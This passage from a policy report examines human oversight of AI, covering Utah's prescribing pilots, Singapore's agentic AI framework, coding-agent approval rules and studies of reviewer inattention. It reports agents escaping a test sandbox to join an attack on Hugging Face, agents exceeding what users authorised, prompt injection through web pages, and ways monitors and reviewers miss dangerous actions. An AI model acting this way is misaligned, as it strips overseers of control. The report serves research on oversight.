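Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, and the service opened in January. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The AI checks the prescription against an outside database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy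 or passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

Under the original agreement, physicians reviewed renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions went out, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state has since changed the first phase so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before moving to the next phase. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets provide little evidence about how well the AI handles blood thinners.

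The results so far are limited. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that Doctronic gave the state and journalists then obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines can have reached that number. The low completion rate may mean that the AI is cautious, or that many patients request medicines it cannot renew.

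Doctronic has said publicly that its AI agrees with physicians 97% of the time and that there have been no adverse events. However, the company can only count the adverse events it hears about. It has to report harms "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who has a stroke three weeks after a prescription is wrongly renewed will go to a hospital, which may never contact Doctronic.

### Evidence about the AI alone

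Most of the frameworks above set oversight from a risk rating made in advance. In Utah, oversight is reduced in stages while the task and the permitted drugs stay the same. The state first limits how much harm an error could do by restricting which drugs the AI may prescribe, and physicians then measure how often it makes mistakes. Nolla's AI may not prescribe oral medicines, including the powerful acne drug isotretinoin, however good its record becomes.

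Utah's staged approach is a better basis for reducing oversight than Canada's mitigation points because it depends on the AI's performance. But it works only if the record measures the AI's decisions before physicians correct them. In the first stage, physicians correct mistakes before any patient is affected, so a lack of injuries wouldn't show that the AI is safe without their review.

Agreement rates avoid that problem if physicians decide before seeing the AI's answer, but they treat all disagreements alike. In 250 renewals, 97% agreement leaves seven or eight disagreements. They could all be about whether to supply 60 or 90 days of a tablet, or one could be about a blood thinner for a patient who has started bleeding. The 95% threshold may also be easy for Nolla to meet, since the company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations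 (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review n prescriptions and find no serious error. If the AI makes a serious error at rate p, and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

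| Reviews with no serious error | Where Utah uses this number | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's first stage | 3% |
| 250 | Doctronic's first phase, now for each group of medicines | 1.2% |
| 500 | The end of Nolla's second stage | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic's first two phases in the original agreement | 0.24% |

Finding no serious errors in 100 cases can't rule out a rate as high as one patient in 34, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

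The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise 60% of them, the bound after 500 clean reviews rises from 0.6% to 1%. Reviewers who have only the AI's information can't detect some errors. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, the AI and a physician reading the same answers will both approve the renewal, and the case will count as an agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the renewal pilot should require access to health records from patients' regular providers. It weighs the advantages of access against how little information American clinicians often have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the AI is worse than current practice, but it doesn't help reviewers find errors caused by missing information.

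Hard stops need a separate calculation, because only patients who should trigger one can test whether the AI misses them. If five of Nolla's first 100 patients should have been stopped and the AI stopped all five, the sample size is five. The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for a sample that small, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the miss rate. An AI that misses 45% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of stopping all five.

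Invented patients can fill this gap. A tester could submit 1,000 cases that should trigger a hard stop, and a perfect result would lower the bound to 0.3% without putting anyone at risk. The state has brought in outside evaluators for the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes independent auditors who stress-test the safeguards. Tests like these would add more to the evidence on hard stops than another few hundred ordinary patients.

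### How much harm the bounds can justify

A bound of 0.6% allows up to 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. For acne creams this is probably tolerable, since the wrong cream will usually irritate the skin or waste a few weeks. The drug list does not limit every harm, though, because Nolla's AI also makes the diagnosis. If it mistakes another disease for acne, the delay could hurt the patient more than the cream does.

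Doctronic's list ranges from vitamin D to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can contribute to a fatal bleed, and a bound of 1.2% is far too loose for such a harm. By the same formula, physicians would need about 30,000 reviews without a fatal error to show that such errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000, and about 300,000 to show that they are rarer than 1 in 100,000.

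The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes that "the evidence we require rises with the risk", but the threshold of 250 is the same for every group of medicines. The state has removed two drugs from the list, flecainide for irregular heartbeats and butalbital for headaches. It could also set a higher threshold for blood thinners than for antihistamines, or permanently require a physician's approval for the riskiest drugs.

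But patients can also die because they run out of medicine. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. An AI that renews blood thinners within minutes for people who would otherwise go without them for two weeks may prevent more strokes than its errors cause. The national figure does not show how many deaths the service would prevent, since people also miss doses because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. To find out, the state could compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew in the usual way, counting both missed doses and hospital admissions.

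### When oversight should tighten again

After the last stage, sampling has to reveal whether the AI has become worse. A small sample does this well only for large changes. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 500 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 50. If the rate of serious errors is 0.6%, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26%.

In about three weeks out of four, the physician would find no serious errors. The physician would need to review ten weeks of samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then the AI would have issued 5,000 prescriptions, about 30 of them with serious errors. If a faulty update raised the serious error rate to 5%, however, the first week's sample would have a 92% chance of containing one.

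Utah tightens oversight mainly in response to harm. In the acne pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing by itself, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. This is a strong rule, and Doctronic's original agreement has no equivalent. The state can demand a plan to fix the problem if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, and it can end the agreement at any time, but the agreement has no provision for returning to an earlier phase.

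A serious error in a sample should be enough to restore full review, even if the patient was unharmed, because waiting for an injury is too late if physicians could have seen the problem in their samples. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 in 1,000, a weekly sample of 50 would trigger full review about once every 20 weeks, which is a tolerable number of interruptions. Physicians should also combine their findings over several weeks to detect a slow decline.

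Physicians should return to checking every case for a time when there is a new version of the AI, a new drug or a sudden influx of older patients, even if no one has found an error. The first 500 reviews covered one version of the AI used by one group of patients, so they are less relevant after such a change. When physicians check only a sample of cases, they can include more of the patients who came close to a hard stop.

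### Objections and replies

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises on the licensing of physicians, objected to the renewal pilot in a letter in April 2026. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), and it strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

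The pilot continued. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals, and the state describes the board's criticism as an intended part of the arrangement. The working group resolves the complaint about consultation, at least for later pilots, but not the question of who should decide whether the evidence is good enough. The board can advise, but the office and the licensing agency sign off on pilots.

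Patient-safety advocates object to AI prescribing in principle. Robert Steinbrook of the watchdog Public Citizen, quoted in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*, called the programme "a dangerous first step" that undermines the clinician's essential role. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, replied to similar worries about the acne pilot that the company had built it to be the opposite of AI that nobody can control. The limited drug list and the patient's right to a free physician consultation at any time support his reply.

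The state also points out that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. This helps with accountability, but the named physician may never have seen the prescription. In its agreement with Doctronic, the state promises not to discipline physicians solely for being named on renewals the AI handled. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must have insurance or cover the cost themselves. Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. These rules give the companies a reason to be careful, but they don't measure how safely the AI prescribes.

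Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also raised a legal objection, telling ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can suspend state rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs FDA review. The state replies that its agreements do not affect the FDA's powers. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in renewals, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

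Utah published draft legislation on 24 November 2026 that sets a strict standard for oversight. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or checking with too little time to judge would not count. By this standard, only the first stage of each pilot includes meaningful review.

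The draft would still allow the later stages, but only inside the sandbox, where an agreement can last at most three years, including extensions. Unless legislators add a permanent route, a clinician would again have to approve every prescription once an AI's agreement ran out, even if the AI had an excellent record.

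## AI agents and human approval of selected actions

Each AI in Utah's pilots does one job, so the state can set one level of review at a time for all of that AI's prescriptions. A single level is harder to set for an AI agent, a system that plans a task and carries it out with software tools, because the same agent may read a file, delete a database and pay a supplier. If a person has to approve every action, most approvals will be for harmless steps such as opening a file, but without any approval requirement the agent can delete the database unchecked.

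Reviewing everything also takes too long. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one:

200 × 20 seconds = 4,000 seconds ≈ 67 minutes.

The reviewer would fall seven minutes further behind every hour and do no other work. If only 5% of the actions needed approval, the reviewer would have ten to check each hour, which would take just over three minutes. The reviewer would have time to spend two minutes on each. This helps only if the dangerous actions are among the ten, so the deployer has to decide in advance which kinds of action a person must approve.

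### Singapore's risk factors for agents

Singapore's Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to help organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, decide which actions need human approval. IMDA launched the first version at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners, and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework keeps the two dimensions of Singapore's 2020 matrix, likelihood and impact, but lists factors that raise each one instead of dividing them into four cells.

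| Factor | Raises | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database | Changes a database |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules a meeting | Sends emails to outsiders |
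| External systems | Both | Uses an internal knowledge base | Browses the open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Lists action points from a transcript | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Runs on software built in-house | Comes from a vendor that discloses little |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Works alone, step by step | Hands work to other agents |

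An agent's access to external systems counts toward both the impact and the likelihood of harm. The agent can do more damage, such as leaking data or overloading someone else's service. It is also more likely to go wrong, because it may read a web page that contains hidden instructions from an attacker.

IMDA gives no rule for combining the factors, so two deployers could still rate the same agent differently, like the two lift companies under the 2020 matrix. IMDA also defines an agent's autonomy partly by how much people are involved. A risk rating based on that definition would be circular, because adding a reviewer would lower it. In its list of factors, IMDA describes autonomy more narrowly, as the agent's freedom to set its own workflow. Deployers can avoid the circularity by using that description when they rate the risk.

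### Limits first, then approvals

IMDA advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they decide what a person must approve. The agent should have only the tools and data that its task requires, and no more authority than the person it acts for. Risky work, such as running new code, can take place in a sandbox, a closed environment with little or no access to other systems. IMDA prefers limits in the software to instructions in a prompt, because an agent that has permission to delete a database table might do so even if it is told not to.

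Some risk remains after these limits, and the organisation has to judge whether it is tolerable. It then chooses checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person. IMDA suggests four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment;
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
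- actions that users have asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The list of checkpoints partly fills a gap in the 2020 matrix, which assigns no degree of oversight to harms that are severe but unlikely. For example, a checkpoint for permanent deletions applies even if the agent almost never deletes the wrong thing. However, the listed checkpoints are examples rather than minimum requirements, and each organisation decides what counts as high-stakes.

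Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses a stricter version of selective approval for its own IT requests. It scores each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of them afterwards. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. PDPC's 2020 method did not include this last category.

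Reversibility is also hard to judge. Dayos classifies access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing someone's access does not retrieve files they have already copied.

The form of an approval request affects how well people review it. IMDA recommends a short request that makes the risk clear, not pages of raw logs. If the agent proposes a complicated plan, letting the reviewer edit it may be more useful than asking for a yes or no. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for both approvals and rejections. This is fairer than the hiring process described earlier, where approval was easier because only an override needed a reason. If no reviewer is available, IMDA suggests that the system should refuse the action.

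IMDA considers automation bias a growing problem, since people tend to trust agents more as agents become more capable. It advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, and to look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Reviewers also need relevant expertise, because someone who asks an agent for code they could not have written may be unable to tell whether it is safe. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent in a large organisation, so it recommends automated monitoring that alerts a person to unusual behaviour.

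### Coding agents at Tencent and GovTech

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks for approval according to the type of action.

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read a file or list a folder | No approval |
| Edit a file | Approval, which lasts until the session ends |
| Run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) | Approval, which lasts permanently for that project or command |
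| Request something from the network | Approval |
| Use an external tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny, with an extra check on first connection |

CodeBuddy's approval rules broadly follow risk, except in how long an approval lasts. Permission to edit files expires with the session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent, even though a shell command can do far more damage than a single edit. Tencent reduces this danger by monitoring commands for signs of an attack. For example, if a user has permanently allowed a command that downloads documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again, provided the monitor detects the change.

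Users and organisations can also change the defaults for each project. A prototype that contains no passwords may need little approval for edits, while a project connected to live systems needs more. The type of project matters even for reading files, because an agent that reads a password could then send it out in a network request. That request may be the last point at which a person can stop the leak.

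CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands. Before it backs up a database, for instance, it tells the user that it will copy and compress the data and leave the original unchanged. This should help people catch more errors. But if the agent that proposed the command also writes the explanation, the explanation may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. IMDA reports no figures on how many dangerous commands CodeBuddy's users stop.

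GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, controlled risk by introducing coding agents in phases. It started with two products in October 2025 and added Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech staff could use the agents, only on low-risk systems, and without connections to external tools. The second phase, which was beginning in May 2026, extends access to other government agencies and then to contractors, and gradually allows connections to approved tools.

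Utah reduces human review as the evidence grows, while GovTech increases the number of people, tools and systems that an agent's mistake could affect. Both approaches limit the effects of early mistakes. Utah's acne pilot has a pass mark for moving to the next phase, but GovTech's account gives none, so outsiders can't judge whether GovTech's evidence was sufficient.

GovTech also learned from the first phase that constant requests put a heavy load on approvers. It now lets users run agents in a sandbox, where some commands need no approval. This is a sensible tradeoff as long as the sandbox works.

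However, isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of AI agents with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. About 1,200 agents communicated anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's report for the AI evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Under IMDA's factors, an agent without access to external systems has a lower risk on both dimensions, but that rating is wrong once the agent gets out. A deployer that relies on a sandbox should therefore also rate the scenario as if the sandbox had failed.

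### Five roles for the user

IMDA's guidance draws on a scale of agent autonomy from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role. In the paper's running example, a user wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help | The user searches for studies, and the agent suggests search terms. |
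| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | The user analyses data while the agent summarises studies. |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and feedback but can't take over directly | The agent asks which topics to explore further. |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems and signs off on consequential actions | The user supplies a password and confirms the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent delivers a finished report. |

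Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, because the agent has the same model and tools at all five levels of autonomy. A developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step, so a deployer can't justify weak oversight by the agent's capability alone.

IMDA reduces the scale to four levels by leaving out the consultant level. Its highest level is also slightly different, because the agent needs no approval but someone may audit its actions afterwards, while Feng and colleagues' observer can watch the logs and use an emergency off-switch. The observer's role is a weak form of human-on-the-loop oversight, because the observer can stop all of the agent's work but can't correct individual actions.

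A single level describes CodeBuddy poorly because its user is an approver when the agent runs shell commands but little more than an observer when it reads files. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose have the same problem. An independent body would certify the maximum level at which an agent can operate in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. The renewal rule is a good one, but a certificate for Level 4 would be much more informative if it also listed the actions that need approval.

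To assign a level, Feng and colleagues suggest first letting the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of the pass mark, a tester offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, not how much supervision it needs to avoid doing harm, since an agent could complete every task unaided but delete somebody's files in the process.

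*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents into risk tiers, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But the difference between Levels 4 and 5 may be small in practice. As Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can do something risky after one quick approval is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval. They don't resolve how to prevent rubber-stamping or how an agent can reliably recognise consequential actions. IMDA's preference for fixed checkpoints in the software partly addresses the second problem, because the agent doesn't have to recognise a payment as consequential if the payment tool always waits for a person.

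### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources of data to study how people supervise Claude models working as agents. Records from Claude Code show whole sessions, but for only one product. A sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a customer's agent, covers many products, but the researchers could not link the calls into complete tasks. They had Claude estimate the risk of each call and whether a person was involved.

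At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in. In the terms used here, this is a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop.

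The interruptions are only weak evidence that people were watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Interrupting also can't undo an action that has already taken effect. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute can miss an entire turn.

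About 80% of tool calls from customers' agents appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Human involvement was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for the simplest ones. These involvement figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none, though they may exclude reviews that customers carry out later in their own systems.

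Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, so requiring human approval for each irreversible action may be practical. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would take one or two irreversible ones, and reviewing each for five minutes would take a person less than ten minutes an hour on average. However, the share will vary widely between agents. Nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering, and an agent that answers customers' emails will take irreversible actions much more often.

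Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, because they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the 67 minutes of review per hour support it. The argument is much weaker against a rule that covers only irreversible actions, since a person has time to check those.

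### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. As with Canada's override records, we can't tell from the rate alone whether the agent behaved well or the reviewer was inattentive. In this invented example, two reviewers each receive 10,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous.

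| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 18 of 20 | 282 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 2 of 20 | 298 | 97% |

A perfect reviewer, who rejected all 20 dangerous requests and nothing else, would still approve 99.8% of requests. IMDA's advice to treat a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping is sound, but a low rate is only a reason to investigate.

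Response times give a better clue if the organisation compares them across requests. Someone who approves both a folder listing and a long deletion command in two seconds is probably reading neither. An expert could also recheck approved requests, but dangerous ones are rare. In the example, a random sample of 500 approvals from each reviewer would contain, on average, about one dangerous request for the inattentive reviewer and 0.1 for the attentive one. Rechecking mainly irreversible actions would be more efficient, as would planting dangerous requests, much as the EDPS suggests planting errors.

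In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Developers may read more carefully when their own projects are at stake. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. The test is therefore good evidence of inattention, which the approval rate alone is not. Most real requests are still likely to be harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so well-behaved agents and inattentive reviewers probably both contribute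 to the 97% approval rate.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans. This supports IMDA's suggestion that people edit plans. Approving a plan does not cover what the agent later does on its own initiative, so irreversible actions still need their own checkpoints.

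Asking for fewer approvals should also help, though perhaps not enough. A reviewer reaches the 50th request in 15 minutes at 200 requests an hour, but in five hours at ten an hour. However, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to tire.

### Automated checks and the remaining reviewer

Anthropic responded by replacing most approvals with an automated check, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. A separate AI model compares each potentially risky action with the user's instructions and blocks it if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. According to Anthropic, this model is not shown the agent's own comments, so they can't lead it to a wrong decision. A person who relies on explanations like CodeBuddy's lacks this protection. After a block, the agent usually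 looks for a safer way to continue. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In the planted test, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Using both would have blocked 943, so the testers would have added very little.

Real mistakes are harder to detect than planted ones. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

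Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

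For such changes, a deployer could let the automated check hold suspicious actions until a person decides. The share of dangerous actions stopped would then be

s × d,

where s is the share that the check holds and d is the share of those that the reviewer rejects. If s is 0.9 and d is 0.6, the two together stop 54%. If the reviewer is as inattentive as the testers were, they stop only about 12%. Blocking every held action without asking anyone would stop 90%.

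A reviewer who sees only the actions that an automated check has blocked can't make the system safer than the check alone, but can release safe actions that were blocked by mistake. Anthropic found that its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about one an hour for an agent that takes 200 actions an hour. A deployer can judge whether releasing them is worth the risk of also releasing dangerous ones by running dangerous test actions through the check, then counting how many reach the reviewer and how many the reviewer approves.

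## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The testers who approved dangerous commands worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. Professionals might be more careful with the kind of decision they make at work. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with people who hire staff or lend money.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

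For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes doing sums and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

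About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, people followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

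| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: repaid on a loan of 100, professionals' choices | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Lending: the AI's recommended applicants | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums, professionals' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: the AI's recommended applicants | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The professionals chose no better with AI than without it, and would have earned more by always following its advice. The AI's advantage is probably inflated, because the researchers trained it on the same pool of applicants and had no separate test set. The team's 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

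People who often ignore an AI can still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. Professionals were less likely to choose Italian applicants when they used the generic AI. The effect on gender bias is less clear. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. According to the report's summary, the generic AI turned this into a bias against women. According to the detailed analysis, gender discrimination fell overall, but male professionals showed a bias against women. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans.

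The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's perspective first and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they could judge "soft" qualities better than the AI, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. In the main experiment, people who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it, so a deployer can't measure reliance by asking its reviewers.

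### People with AI against the better of the two alone

According to the EDPS, one of the flawed assumptions behind oversight is that people and machines work better together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

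The losses appeared in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks that involved creating something went better. The human-AI combination tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. One likely reason is that a person has to judge when to overrule the AI, and someone who is usually less accurate than the AI will often overrule it when it is right.

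Whether combining human reviewers with AI counts as a success depends on the alternative. A hospital that now relies on doctors alone should ask whether they do better with AI. A hospital that is considering letting the AI decide alone should compare doctors using AI with the AI alone, to see whether a reviewer would make it safer. Oversight frameworks mostly assume that AI with a human reviewer does better than AI alone.

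*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later medical trials, which have mostly strengthened the case for giving doctors AI. In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither of the last two trials showed that doctors with AI clearly outperform the AI alone.

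### Missed errors and wrongful overrides

A single accuracy score can't show whether a reviewer misses the AI's errors or rejects its correct answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to separate the two. In the study, 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA and the medical texts it cited. They judged whether each text supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own.

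Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. Based on the published counts, the 736 final answers break down as follows.

| | Physician ended right | Physician ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA was wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians therefore ended up right on only 34% of CORA's errors. Chanda and colleagues report a higher figure, 64.6%, for the share of physicians who kept a right answer when CORA contradicted it. That figure leaves out 44 cases in which the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, none of which the physician corrected. Reviewers who find the same questions hard as the AI does are a poor safeguard, even if they are willing to disagree with it.

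Two other medical experiments allow the same comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using AI to diagnose autism in children were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

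Pathologists did much less harm in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which they reviewed cases with and without AI. In 0.6% of observations they became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and in 0.2% they adopted an AI error in a way that counted as harm. In the dermatology study, 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%) were cases where physicians gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from CORA. But these percentages are shares of all cases, so they fall when the AI makes fewer errors, even if reviewers are no better at catching them.

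### When these reviewers would help

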